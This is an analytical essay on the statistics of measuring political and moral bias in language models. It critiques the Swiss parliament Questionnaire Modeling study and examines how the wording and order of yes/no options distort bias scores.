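A bias score based on a sample of respondents would come out differently with another sample. The score is the average of the individual differences between prediction and answer, so its standard error is

s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of those differences and n is the number of respondents. This is a paired standard error, because it compares each prediction with the same person's answer. A simpler calculation uses only the human answers. The standard error of the observed yes-share is √(h(1 − h) / n), or 3.6 points for 192 people who divided evenly.

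The simpler calculation is correct for a model that gives everyone the same probability, but it can be very inaccurate for other models. Here are the paired standard errors for 192 respondents, half of whom said yes.

| What the model does | Standard error of the bias score |
|---|---|
| Gives 90% to the correct answer for everyone | 0.7 points |
| Gives everyone the same probability | 3.6 points |
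| Gives 90% to the wrong answer for everyone | 6.5 points |

An accurate model's score has a small standard error because its predictions rise and fall with the answers. If a different sample included more people who said yes, the average prediction would rise too, so the gap between them would change little. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses the same fact to estimate averages from a few real observations and many predictions. If the predictions are good, the resulting confidence interval is narrower than one based on the real observations alone.

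Haller and colleagues seem to have calculated their standard errors from the human answers alone. On digitalisation, for example, they report a standard error of 2.4 points for every Llama model and for GPT-3.5, although the models' predictions were very different. This probably makes the scores of their most accurate models look less precise than they are. When a model is almost sure of every answer, the difference between its prediction and a person's answer is close to 0 if the prediction is correct and close to 1 or −1 if it is wrong. If such a model is wrong about 5% of 180 people, the standard error is about 1.7 points. The formula for the share of people who answered yes would give up to 3.7 points.

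Comparing two models is easier. If both predict the answers of the same people to the same question, the observed yes-share is the same in both scores, so subtracting one score from the other leaves only the average difference between the models' predictions. The right standard error for comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version therefore comes from the person-by-person differences in their predictions. Overlapping error bars calculated from the human answers provide very little evidence about whether the two models differ.

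Chance also inflates the average absolute score, which is the average size of a model's scores on several questions, ignoring their signs. Chance errors in opposite directions can't cancel out, so even a model with no bias gets a positive result. If the errors follow a bell curve, the expected result for an unbiased model is about 0.8 times the standard error, or 2.9 points when the standard error is 3.6. With 20 respondents instead of 192, it would be about 9 points.

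Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest average absolute score in the experiment, 5.0 points over seven questions. Its reported standard errors average 3.5 points, and an unbiased model with standard errors that size would average about 2.8 points by chance. The question on state security measures accounts for more than half of the sum of the seven absolute scores. The other six average 2.5 points in absolute value, no more than chance would produce given the reported standard errors. With the smaller paired standard errors, one or two of them might still be larger than chance would explain.

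One correction is to square each score, subtract its squared standard error and average the results. Chance then adds nothing on average, although the result for a nearly unbiased model can be slightly negative.

### When nearly everyone answered

All these standard errors assume that the respondents are a small sample from a much larger group. In the Swiss data, 192 of 200 elected candidates filled in the questionnaire, so this assumption doesn't hold if the aim is to describe those 200 people.

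The usual correction for sampling from a small group multiplies the standard error by √((N − n) / (N − 1)), where N is the size of the group and n is the number surveyed. With 192 of 200 politicians surveyed, this reduces the standard error from 3.6 points to 0.7. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives the underlying rule for random samples. Whether a given person is in the sample has a variance of f(1 − f), where f is the fraction of the group surveyed, so this uncertainty disappears when everyone takes part. The correction is only approximate here because the eight missing politicians were not chosen at random. Leaving out neutral answers also reduces the number of respondents on each question.

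The larger standard error makes more sense if the 192 politicians are meant to represent a wider population. Haller and colleagues describe their respondents as representative of a population, and they assume that elected candidates represent the Swiss electorate better than the full set of candidates does. But voters chose these politicians from party lists, and formulas for random sampling can't measure how far their opinions differ from the public's. The smaller standard error is therefore better for statements about this parliament, but neither is adequate for statements about Swiss voters.

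Surveying everyone also doesn't remove other sources of uncertainty, such as the wording of the question and the order of the examples, either of which could change the model's predictions.

### The same measure in weather forecasting and medicine

Meteorologists called this quantity the mean error long before anyone applied it to language models. *Forecast verification*, a guide by the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research (JWGFVR), defines the mean error as the average of forecast minus observation and notes that it is "also called the (additive) bias". It equals the bias score when the forecast is a probability and the observation is 1 or 0.

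The guide warns that a bad forecast can have a mean error of zero if its errors cancel out. In its example, ten temperature forecasts were 0.8°C too warm on average, but the typical error was 2.8°C because some forecasts were too warm and others too cold.

Medical researchers use the term "calibration-in-the-large" for comparing the average predicted risk of an illness with the share of patients who have it. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe it as the weakest of four levels of agreement between predictions and outcomes. These levels can also be applied to survey answers.

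| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Mean | The average prediction equals the observed yes-share |
| Weak | In addition, the predictions are on average neither too extreme nor too close together |
| Moderate | Of the people given a 30% chance of saying yes, 30% said yes, and likewise for every other percentage |
| Strong | The predictions match the observed shares for every combination of earlier answers |

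A bias score of zero establishes only mean calibration, the first of four levels defined by Van Calster and colleagues. They consider the last level, strong calibration, utopian. Even moderate calibration, the third level, doesn't require a model to tell people apart. Cruz and colleagues point out that a model that predicts the population average for everyone is calibrated by definition.

The sign convention varies. *Learning patient-level prediction models across multiple healthcare databases* subtracts the predicted risk from the observed risk, so a positive value means the model underestimated the risk. Anyone comparing results across fields has to check the order of subtraction.

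The score measures a model's average error but doesn't show how that error is spread across cases. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour, 23% more than the model's probabilities implied, which gives a bias score of about −9 points. A plot of predicted against observed risks showed that the model underestimated the risk across almost the whole range. A model that was badly wrong about one group of women and right about the rest could have had the same score.

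For this reason, Van Calster and colleagues call the ratio of observed to expected cases "only a partial assessment of calibration" and recommend the plot. In an earlier article, they mention a suggested minimum for a precise curve of 200 people with the outcome and 200 without it. The Swiss parliament has only 192 respondents in total, too few to meet that minimum.

For small samples, the 2019 article accepts a simpler check that needs only two numbers, an intercept and a slope. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) gives the usual formula, which is

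log-odds of the real answer being yes = α + β × log-odds of the prediction

The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), which is zero when p is 50%. The researcher fits the intercept α and the slope β to the data. Perfect predictions would give α = 0 and β = 1.

This check would be useful for bias scores because it can distinguish a lean towards "yes" or "no" from a pull towards 50%. If the model's log-odds are all half as large as they should be, its predictions are too close to 50%. The bias score would then be positive or negative depending on which answer the majority gave, but the fit gives β = 2 and α = 0, which correctly indicates no lean. If the model instead shifts everyone's log-odds towards "yes" by the same amount, β stays at 1 and α becomes negative.

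Temperature divides the log-odds when each answer has one spelling, so a slope of 2 means that a temperature of 0.5 would have given the predictions the right spread. The check needs predictions that vary between respondents, because the slope can't be estimated when a model gives everyone nearly the same probability.

A model's average prediction can also be wrong partly because the model is used on a different population from the one it was developed on. According to the 2019 article, a medical model developed where a disease is common may overestimate the risk where the disease is rarer. Similarly, a language model trained mostly on text about other countries may overestimate how many Swiss politicians hold a view. Its bias score would then reflect an error about Switzerland rather than a tendency to favour the view.

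Van Calster and colleagues advise against directly comparing models tested on different populations. If one model scores +5 when tested on Swiss politicians and another scores +10 when tested on American voters, that doesn't show that the second is more biased. To compare them, a researcher would have to test both on the same people and the same questions.

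## The experiment on Swiss members of parliament

Before the Swiss parliamentary election of 2023, candidates filled in a questionnaire for Smartvote, a website that helps voters find candidates who share their views. Haller and colleagues used the published answers of the 192 respondents who won seats. They used 60 policy questions as in-context examples and seven statements about values as target questions.

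In Questionnaire Modeling, each prompt is a conversation in which a user asks the 60 policy questions in the questionnaire's order and an assistant gives one politician's real answers. The user then asks whether the assistant agrees with one of the seven statements, and the model predicts the reply.

Haller and colleagues tested eight models. Five were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. They tested base and instruction-tuned models at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), but only an instruction-tuned model at 405 billion. The other three were the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. All eight are now old, so the experiment is more useful as a test of the method than as a guide to how current models lean.

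### Why the examples come from real people

If a researcher used the same 60 answers in every prompt, the score would largely depend on whose answers they were. Using each politician's answers in turn is meant to solve this.

In a hypothetical parliament of 60 left-wing and 40 right-wing members, 90% of the left and 10% of the right agree with a statement, so the observed yes-share is 58%. A model that uses the example answers well predicts 90% after a left-wing questionnaire and 10% after a right-wing one. Across all 100 members, its predictions also average 58%, so its score is zero. With only a left-wing member's answers in the prompt, the same model would score +32.

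The examples still influence the average, but the prompts and the baseline use answers from the same people, so a model that infers correctly from the examples gets the right average. A model that responds to them only half as strongly, predicting 70% and 30%, averages 54% and scores −4.

Averaging over people can't remove an influence that is the same in every prompt, such as the order of the questions. Haller and colleagues tested the effect of order by putting the examples in six new orders, three of which kept the original last example. They also removed a quarter, half or three quarters of the examples, either keeping or dropping the last one. The last example strongly influenced the scores in both tests. Removing examples seemed to matter even more than reordering them, but the researchers could not separate the effect of a shorter prompt from that of losing particular questions.

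Other researchers have found the same sensitivity in very different tasks. In *SMMILE* (2025), a test of medical questions with images, accuracy was up to 71 points higher when the last example had the same answer as the question. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traces the effect to parts of the model that give more weight to later examples, and finds other parts that counteract it. When the counteracting parts were disabled, the model tended to give whichever answer came last. According to *Task Schema and Binding* (2025), the effect is 43% stronger on tasks where the model has little prior knowledge, which could well be the case for the opinions of individual Swiss politicians.

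In the Swiss experiment, the last example is always the question of whether Switzerland should return to strict neutrality. Suppose a model gives the answer to that question a weight of one fifth in each prediction, but otherwise predicts the digitalisation answers perfectly. If 35% of the politicians said yes on neutrality (an invented figure), the model would average 78% on digitalisation instead of 89% and score −11. Adding respondents wouldn't reduce this error. Shuffling the examples separately for each politician would prevent one question from having this much influence, although copying would still pull the predictions towards the average yes-share of all 60 examples.

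### The scores

The table gives the bias scores of the five Llama models in percentage points, with the statements shortened.

| Statement | Observed yes-share | 8B base | 8B instruction-tuned | 70B base | 70B instruction-tuned | 405B instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The innocent have nothing to fear from state security measures | 45.4% | +12.3 | +31.5 | +8.2 | 0.0 | −19.8 |
| In the long term, everyone benefits from a free market | 62.0% | +6.9 | −6.9 | +0.6 | +4.2 | +2.1 |
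| The state needs to redistribute income and wealth | 47.7% | +9.5 | +3.7 | +3.4 | +4.9 | −0.9 |
| It is best for a child when one parent stays home | 29.9% | +17.7 | −28.9 | +21.0 | −26.5 | +2.2 |
| Digitalisation offers more opportunities than risks | 88.9% | −26.8 | −73.1 | −23.5 | +0.9 | +6.8 |
| Punishing criminals matters more than reintegrating them | 48.9% | −3.6 | −26.4 | −2.9 | −18.8 | −1.9 |
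| Stronger environmental protection is necessary, even at a cost to growth | 52.0% | +13.1 | +30.6 | +4.5 | +10.8 | −1.3 |
| Average absolute score | | 12.8 | 28.7 | 9.2 | 9.4 | 5.0 |
| Average personalization accuracy | | 48.8% | 64.1% | 54.5% | 83.9% | 88.8% |

Among the instruction-tuned Llamas, the average absolute score falls from 28.7 points to 9.4 and then 5.0 as the models get larger, while personalization accuracy rises. GPT-3.5 resembles the smallest of them, with an average absolute score of 30.8 points and an accuracy of 65.8%, compared with 61.6% for always giving the majority's answer.

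Haller and colleagues report an average of 28.7 ± 14.0 points, but the 14.0 seems to be the standard error of the average signed score. For the absolute scores, the standard errors across the seven statements are about 9, 4 and 3 points for the three model sizes. The trend is therefore somewhat clearer than it appears from the printed figures, though it comes from three models in one family.

### What instruction tuning changed

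The score changed sign after instruction tuning in four of the 14 Llama comparisons. These were the 8B model on the free market, the 70B model on digitalisation, and both models on parenting. Haller and colleagues describe the effect of instruction tuning as relatively small in most cases, but the score moved by more than 10 points in nine of the 14 comparisons.

The average predictions suggest that the flip on parenting was not a change of opinion. The 70B model scored +21.0 before instruction tuning, as if it favoured stay-at-home parents, and −26.5 afterwards. But the base model gave "yes" an average probability of 51%, so the pull towards one half accounts for nearly all of its score, and less than a point remains as a possible lean towards yes.

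The same correction changes the sign on digitalisation. The 70B base model scored −23.5, about 15 points above the −39 that a prediction of 50% for everyone would give. That may be a lean towards technology, or it may be partial knowledge that most politicians would agree. (This correction is exact only when a model predicts the same for everyone, but the 70B base model came close to that. Its predictions had a standard deviation of 9 points across all statements and politicians.)

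After instruction tuning, the 70B model seems to have predicted the majority's answer for every politician on both statements, because its accuracy equals the majority's share on each. On digitalisation, its average yes-probability was 90%, close to the real share of yes-answers, and it scored +0.9. On parenting, its average was 3%, while the real share was 30%, and it scored −26.5. It failed to tell the politicians apart on either statement, but its confidence produced a large score only on parenting. Three other instruction-tuned models (the 8B Llama, OLMo and GPT-3.5) have the same accuracy on parenting, 70.1%, so they probably predicted "no" for everyone too.

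The base models predicted between 77% and 82% of the answers correctly on redistribution and the environment, but only 15% to 31% on state security, parenting and punishment. Random guessing would get about half right, so on those three topics the models were responding to the politicians' earlier answers, but in the wrong direction.

A likely explanation is that the base models continued each person's habit of saying yes or no. Many of the 60 policy questions propose something the left usually supports, such as a minimum wage, an inheritance tax or a ban on single-use plastic, so left-wing politicians probably said yes more often. Predicting "yes" for anyone who has often said yes gives the right answer on redistribution, which the left supports, but the wrong one on harsher punishment, which it tends to oppose.

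The bias score doesn't reveal this failure. On punishment, the base models were 22% and 24% accurate, but their bias scores of −3.6 and −2.9 were among the closest to zero in the table. Across all seven statements, the 70B model's average absolute score was nearly the same before and after instruction tuning (9.2 and 9.4 points), although its accuracy rose by 29 points. Comparing base and instruction-tuned models on the bias score alone is therefore risky, even though Questionnaire Modeling makes the comparison possible.

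### Rewording the statements

The examples were partly meant to make scores less dependent on wording. To test this, Haller and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write paraphrases of each statement and kept 50 of them. For the statement on state security, one paraphrase began "Innocent individuals have no need to fear", and another said that "clean-handed individuals" need not be afraid. They computed a bias score for each paraphrase, using about a tenth of the politicians to save time, and took the standard deviation of the 50 scores.

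The experiment compared three kinds of prompt: one with no examples, one with 60 questions and the politician's real answers, and one with the same questions and random answers. The random answers serve as a control. If they stabilise the scores as well as real answers do, the benefit comes from showing the model the answer format rather than from information about the person.

| Model | No examples | Random answers | Real answers |
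|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B base | no usable answers | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama 70B base | no usable answers | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| OLMo base | no usable answers | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Llama 8B instruction-tuned | 23.3 | 16.5 | 16.2 |
| Llama 70B instruction-tuned | 25.7 | 17.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama 405B instruction-tuned | 30.1 | 19.9 | 11.5 |
| OLMo instruction-tuned | 37.4 | 11.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.2 | 21.5 | 21.7 |

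For most models, random answers worked about as well as real ones. Real answers clearly helped only the two largest Llamas, and for GPT-3.5 neither kind of example made much difference.

However, random answers often led to different bias scores. The sign of the score changed for the 70B base model on the environment and for the 405B model on the free market. Random answers don't describe any actual member of parliament, so a model that uses them well would not be expected to reproduce parliament's average. The control therefore supports using examples for stability, but also shows that stable scores can depend heavily on what the examples contain.

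The low figures for base models are not strong evidence of reliability either, because a model that gives 50% to everyone, whatever the question, would have a standard deviation of zero. OLMo's base version, which always preferred "no", scored zero on digitalisation.

The averages also hide large differences between statements. For the 405B model, the standard deviation was 26.1 points on state security and 38.4 on digitalisation, but no more than 5.3 on any other statement. Bias scores on one question can differ by at most 100 points, so their standard deviation can't exceed 50. A figure of 38.4 suggests that the model mostly predicted "yes" for some wordings and mostly "no" for others. GPT-3.5 wrote the paraphrases, and Haller and colleagues describe no check of their content, so some may have changed the meaning. The smaller instruction-tuned Llamas and GPT-3.5 also had standard deviations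 between 26 and 41 on these two statements.

This is a reason to check whether the effect of model size depends on state security and digitalisation. Without these two, the average absolute scores of the three instruction-tuned Llamas still fall as model size increases, from 19.3 to 13.0 to 1.7 points.

### A paired standard error for the largest model

The published accuracy is enough to estimate a paired standard error for the 405B model, because the model gave most answers a probability of yes near 0% or 100%. Its predictions had a standard deviation of 46.4 points, close to the maximum of 50.

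If every prediction were exactly 0% or 100%, the average squared difference between prediction and answer would equal the error rate, which gives

standard error = √((1 − accuracy − score²) / n)

On the environment, accuracy was 94.4% and the score was −1.3 points, with n = 177. The error rate is therefore 0.056 and the squared score is about 0.0002, which gives a standard error of 1.8 points rather than the printed 3.8.

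| Statement | Bias score | Printed standard error | Estimated paired standard error | Standard deviation across paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State security | −19.8 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 26.1 |
| Free market | +2.1 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| Redistribution | −0.9 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Parenting | +2.2 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Digitalisation | +6.8 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 38.4 |
| Punishment | −1.9 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
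| Environment | −1.3 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Pairing roughly halves the standard error on four statements, but slightly increases it on state security and digitalisation. On digitalisation, the model's accuracy was 88.3%, slightly lower than it would have been if the model had always predicted yes, so its predictions can't have followed the individual answers closely enough for pairing to help.

Even with the smaller standard errors, five of the seven scores are within about 1.2 standard errors of zero. Haller and colleagues also counted five very weak biases, so their conclusion holds. The score for state security is five standard errors from zero, and the score for digitalisation is 2.6. Rewording the statements also changed these two scores the most, by far more than the choice of respondents would. The two clearest biases of the most accurate model may therefore depend on the particular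 wording of the statements.

### Figures that don't fit together

In their discussion, Haller and colleagues write that the 70B and 405B instruction-tuned models are strongly biased against the statement on state security, and that this bias persists as models get larger. In their tables, however, the 8B model scored +31.5, the 70B model 0.0 and the 405B model −19.8, so the score changed direction with size. The 70B model got 28% of its predictions wrong, but the errors cancelled out. They also write that the 8B base model was biased towards yes on everything except digitalisation, but it scored −3.6 on punishment.

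The printed formula for variability across paraphrases has a mistake. For K paraphrases, it is

√((score₁² + score₂² + … + scoreₖ²) / K)

A standard deviation requires subtracting the average score from each score before squaring, but the formula for variability omits this step. Under that formula, a model that scored −94.5 on every paraphrase would have a variability of 94.5, although its score never changed. OLMo's base version scored −94.5 on the original wording of the digitalisation statement, and its reported variability there is 0.0. The actual calculation therefore probably subtracted the average, and only the formula is wrong.

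The detailed results also list a variability of 0.0 for many base models prompted without examples. Since these models usually gave no usable answer, the zeros probably indicate missing data rather than perfect stability.

OLMo has a more serious problem. Its base version scored below the possible minimum on redistribution and the environment as well as on digitalisation. On redistribution, it scored −70.3 against a yes-share of 47.7%. Even if the yes and no answers had been swapped, making the yes-share 52.3%, that score would be impossible with everyone counted. The instruction-tuned version also scored below the minimum on state security, with −68.1 against a yes-share of 45.4%.

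The calculation probably dropped politicians with missing answers here too, and the number dropped can be calculated from the published accuracies. On redistribution, the base model always answered "no" and was correct for 19.2% of the 172 politicians, or 33 people. If the 78 politicians who said yes also remained, they made up 70.3% of the resulting 111. The printed standard error of 4.4 points also fits 111 people, while 172 people would give 3.8.

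The same calculation for all seven statements leaves 881 of the 1,222 answers. On redistribution, 57 of the 61 missing politicians had said no, and on parenting, 43 of the 52 had said yes. Excluding digitalisation, almost 90% of the missing answers were on the side people usually consider conservative. OLMo's scores therefore compare the model with a parliament from which many conservatives are missing.

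On parenting, this makes the base model look almost unbiased, with a score of −5.4. If it had answered "no" for all 164 politicians, the score would have been −29.9. The average absolute score would rise only from 50.8 to 53.5 points, but the scores on individual statements are unusable. The Llama models seem unaffected, since their standard errors fit the full number of politicians.

### Accuracy and bias

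Across eight models and seven statements, Haller and colleagues found a correlation of −0.63 between personalization accuracy and the absolute bias score, so more accurate models tended to have smaller absolute scores. This is weaker evidence than it may seem for the claim that better models are less politically biased.

Part of the relationship is arithmetical. If a model is certain of every prediction and correct 95% of the time, its score can't exceed 5 points in either direction, whatever its politics. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't be fully separated from accuracy.

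OLMo also has a large influence on the correlation. Its missing answers count as errors in the accuracy and distort the bias scores. Recalculating the correlation from the published tables gives −0.63 with OLMo and −0.42 without it.

The reported significance (p < 0.001) assumes that the 56 pairs of numbers are independent, but each model appears seven times and each statement eight times. When observations are grouped like this, ordinary standard errors can be much too small. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on a test with several questions about each passage of text, the correct standard error was three times the ordinary one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem by resampling whole questions instead of single paraphrases. Resampling whole statements here would leave a lot of uncertainty,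 because there are only seven. When each statement was analysed separately, the correlation was significant only for redistribution, digitalisation and the environment.

The direct comparisons between base and instruction-tuned Llamas don't fit the pattern. Instruction tuning raised the 8B model's accuracy by 15 points but also more than doubled its average absolute score.

### Whether the examples hide a model's own leaning

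A model that adapted perfectly to each politician would score zero on every statement, even if it gave every user the same partisan answer when asked without examples. A critic could therefore object that the 405B model's low scores show only that it adapts well to the examples, and do not reveal its own leaning.

In reply, Haller and colleagues point to their contextual definition of bias. They also doubt that a model has a single inherent bias, because its answers depend on the structure of the prompt.

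Their own results partly support this reply. Without examples, the 405B model's score varied by 30.1 points across paraphrases, the most of any Llama model, so asking the question directly doesn't reliably measure any underlying leaning either. But the reply supports the definition, not the broader claim that larger models are less biased. The test counts following a partisan user's opinions as success, and Haller and colleagues concede that this ability can be undesirable.

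Haller and colleagues speculate that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 not to follow earlier answers too closely, so that users couldn't lead it into extreme political statements. If they are right, this training made the model look more biased. Reporting scores with and without examples would help readers distinguish a model that is less influenced by context from one with a strong leaning, at least on statements where paraphrasing makes little difference.

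### Do surveys work on base models?

The Swiss experiment seems to conflict with a later finding about base models. In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) report that the survey method was found "not applicable to base LLMs", citing *Polyglots or Multitudes?* by Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026). Yvon is an author of both papers.

Labat and colleagues gave more than thirty models questions from the European Values Study, a survey about topics such as work, family and the environment. Each question had five possible answers, from strong agreement to strong disagreement, and the prompts contained no examples. They asked each question in eight languages, listed the answers in all 120 possible orders, labelled them with letters or numbers, and ended the prompt in three different ways. Combining these variations gave 5,760 prompts per question. For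 each prompt, they took the most probable label as the model's answer.

They measured consistency as the share of prompts that produced a model's most common answer. Choosing at random would give 20%. On the ten questions that every model received, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 27.6% and the instruction-tuned version scored 62.7%. The order of the answers influenced the base version much more. Knowing the order removed about 41% of the uncertainty about its answer, compared with about 14% for the instruction-tuned version.

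Labat and colleagues continued with the seven models that exceeded 40% consistency, all of them instruction-tuned, but did not conclude that surveys are unusable on base models. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B narrowly missed the threshold at 40.0%, while several instruction-tuned models scored below 30%. They did not test paraphrases, so their results concern the layout and language of the prompt rather than the wording of the statements.

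The two studies are compatible. Haller and colleagues also found base models unusable without examples, and got yes or no answers by adding 60 answered questions. Their low variability figures describe rewording, while Labat and colleagues found that the order of the options was the main problem. The Swiss prompts always mention "yes" before "no". Haller and colleagues expected other changes to the prompt to have effects similar to or weaker than those of paraphrasing, but the results for base models give reason to doubt this. Still, an order effect found with five labelled options may not occur in a prompt with two answer words and 60 examples. Reversing the order of "yes" and "no" throughout the Swiss prompts would test this directly.

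Lerner and Yvon measure a model's perplexity on the words of different political parties instead of asking it survey questions. Perplexity is lower when a text is more predictable to the model. A base model needs no examples for this because it was trained to predict text. On speeches from the European Parliament, the perplexities of the base and instruction-tuned versions of the Qwen and Llama models had a correlation of 0.99 across parties. Lerner and Yvon conclude that instruction tuning hardly affects how fairly a model treats the parties.

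That is consistent with the sign changes in the Swiss data, because instruction tuning could change a model's answer about stay-at-home parents without changing its familiarity with each party's language. Perplexity depends on vocabulary and subject matter as well as political position, so some of the agreement between versions may reflect which speeches are harder to predict. Perplexity is a useful second way to compare base and instruction-tuned models, but it can't replace a yes-probability for measuring whether a model overestimates support for a particular statement.

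## Experiments that change the form of the question

The 50-paraphrase test in the Swiss experiment changed the wording of each statement, but agreeing always meant answering "yes", and the prompt always mentioned "yes" before "no". If a model is more likely to choose a particular word, or the option in a particular place in the prompt, that tendency becomes part of its bias score. Several experiments have varied these features separately, and the effects can be larger than most of the scores in the Swiss data.

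### Shuffling the options

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested 43 models on 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. The questions ask for facts such as a person's sex, health insurance and income. The researchers labelled each option with a letter and took the model's rescaled probabilities for the letters as its answer. The models, which include GPT-2 and GPT-4, are now old, but the method is still common.

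One question asks whether a person has given birth in the past 12 months. In an illustration, when A means yes, a model gives a probability of 0.82 to "A" and 0.11 to "B", so its normalised yes-probability is 88%. When A means no, it gives 0.80 to "A" and 0.15 to "B", so its yes-probability is 16%. The average over the two orders is 52%, which suggests that nearly all of the apparent yes in the first order came from a preference for the letter A.

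Every model had a substantial bias of this kind, and it was about as strong in instruction-tuned models as in base models. Averaged over different orders, the base models' answers were almost evenly spread on every question. GPT-4 came closest to the census figures, but its answers were nearer to them than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

Shuffling the options therefore doesn't make a model's answers resemble people's. An even split still distorts the bias score, as it did for the Llama base models on parenting and digitalisation. It can also make a model seem close to a social group. Santurkar and colleagues found base models most aligned with lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that these groups' answers were closer to an even spread than those of other income, political and religious groups.

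### Asking whether a model approves and whether it opposes

A researcher can test whether a model favours the word "yes" itself by asking a second question in which "no" means accepting the proposal. In an ordinary yes/no question, "yes" always means accepting it, so a preference for the word looks just like an opinion. Shuffling the options doesn't test for this preference.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked models opposite yes-no questions about the same moral dilemmas. Huang (2026) describes their result in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* as a "yes-no bias" in which models gave the same answer to both questions far more often than people's sensitivity to wording would explain. Huang investigated where the bias comes from, using ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations, which differ mainly in how much the model reasons before answering. The experiment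 took 1.35 million trials, most in July and August 2026.

The trials used 20 dilemmas on subjects such as assisted dying and the redistribution of wealth. In each, one course of action breaks a moral rule or harms someone for the greater good, and the other follows the rule. A model reads the story and answers a question that begins with "Do you approve" or "Do you oppose" and ends with a description of the first course. Huang calls the two versions of the question a flip pair.

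Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the course when "yes" means endorsing it, and p₋ the probability that it endorses the course when "no" means endorsing it. Then

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull of the form = p₊ − p₋

Both run from −1 to +1. A real opinion moves p₊ and p₋ in the same direction, so it cancels out in the difference, while a preference for one answer word moves them in opposite directions and cancels out in the sum.

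Suppose a model answers yes to "Do you approve" 30% of the time and yes to "Do you oppose" 20% of the time. Then p₊ is 0.30 and p₋ is 0.80, because it answered no to the second question 80% of the time. Its stance is +0.10, slightly in favour, and the pull is −0.50, towards "no". The two endorsement rates average 55%, but a researcher who asked only one question would have reported 30% or 80%.

The pull is easy to convert into bias-score points, because rearranging the two formulas gives

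p₊ = (1 + stance + pull) / 2

A pull of −0.50 therefore lowers the yes-probability on the first question by 25 points. If 55% of people endorsed the course, the model would score −25 on that question, even though its average over the pair matches theirs.

### Separating the word, its position and the verdict

A pull towards "no" has at least three possible causes. The model may favour the word "no", or it may favour whichever option comes last. It may also tend to reject whatever the question proposes, regardless of the word it has to use. Huang separates the effect of position by repeating the flip pair with "no" printed before "yes":

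position = (pull with yes first − pull with no first) / 2

word = (pull with yes first + pull with no first) / 2

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had a pull of −0.91 when "yes" was listed first, the largest in the experiment. This divides into −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for its position, which implies a pull of −0.49 when "no" is listed first.

The word term still doesn't separate the word "no" from the act of rejecting, so Huang replaced the words with letters. In one prompt, "A" means yes and "B" means no, and in another the letters are reversed. Combining the two letter assignments with the two verbs and the two orders gives eight prompts, in which each letter and each position stands for yes as often as for no. Huang calls any remaining preference for the affirmative answer "verdict attachment".

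When the answer options were letters, Sonnet 4.5 had almost no preference between affirming and rejecting (+0.04, with an interval that includes zero). Its lean towards "no" therefore came from the word and its place in the prompt. On an average dilemma, a lean of −0.91 lowers the yes-probability by about 45 percentage points, a larger shift than nearly every score in the Swiss table.

The exact size is uncertain because 19% of Sonnet 4.5's yes/no replies contained no readable answer. Each comparison needs a set of four matching replies, and only 42.6% of these sets were complete. The comparison with letters uses 11 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis.

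GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning off showed nearly the reverse pattern. Its pull on the ordinary flip pair was −0.08, with an interval that includes zero, and its word term was −0.03. But its verdict attachment was +0.42, the largest in the experiment. This means it gave the affirmative answer to about 71% of the approve and oppose questions, compared with 50% for a consistent model. Huang repeated the test with other pairs of labels and at three levels of reasoning, and all 15 results were positive, from +0.16 to +0.42.

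Huang concludes that a balanced yes/no test passes exactly the models whose largest bias it cannot detect. This seems too strong for the bias score. The word term and verdict attachment both measure how far a model's share of affirmative answers departs from half, the first with words and the second with letters. If Luna always favoured the affirmative, the yes/no test would have detected it. Either a pull towards the word "no" cancels the preference in that test, or the preference appears only with other labels. In both cases, the net effect on an ordinary yes/no question is only about −4 points, whereas with letters it would be about +21.

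A rerun in Huang's supplement suggests that the two effects cancel. The new pair of questions asks about one course of action and then the other, instead of replacing "approve" with "oppose". Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with an interval that includes zero, while its word term moved from −0.03 to −0.29. The gap between letters and words was 0.45 in the first version and 0.42 in the second. These results fit a fairly steady pull towards the word "no", combined with a preference for the affirmative that depends on how the question is phrased. Sonnet 4.5's pull was just as strong in the rerun, at −0.96.

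Reasoning reduced the largest effects. With a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens, Sonnet 4.5's pull moved 0.70 closer to zero. Luna's verdict attachment fell to +0.22 at high effort, while its flip-pair result hardly changed. OpenAI's current models return token probabilities only with reasoning off, so the original bias-score method may measure models in the setting where the form of the question matters most.

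### Saying no to both questions

Someone who neither approves nor opposes an action can sensibly answer no to both questions. Huang acknowledges that yes/no answers can't fully distinguish this neutrality from inconsistency, but gives three reasons to doubt that neutrality explains the results.

The most convincing evidence is that Sonnet 4.5's lean towards "no" disappeared when letters replaced the words "yes" and "no". The questions were the same, so a neutral model could still have rejected both courses of action. Huang also found that when models answered in their own words, 97.5% of replies committed to one course of action. GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning off was about as undecided as Sonnet 4.5, with 17 of 18 dilemmas near its tipping point, but its word term was close to zero.

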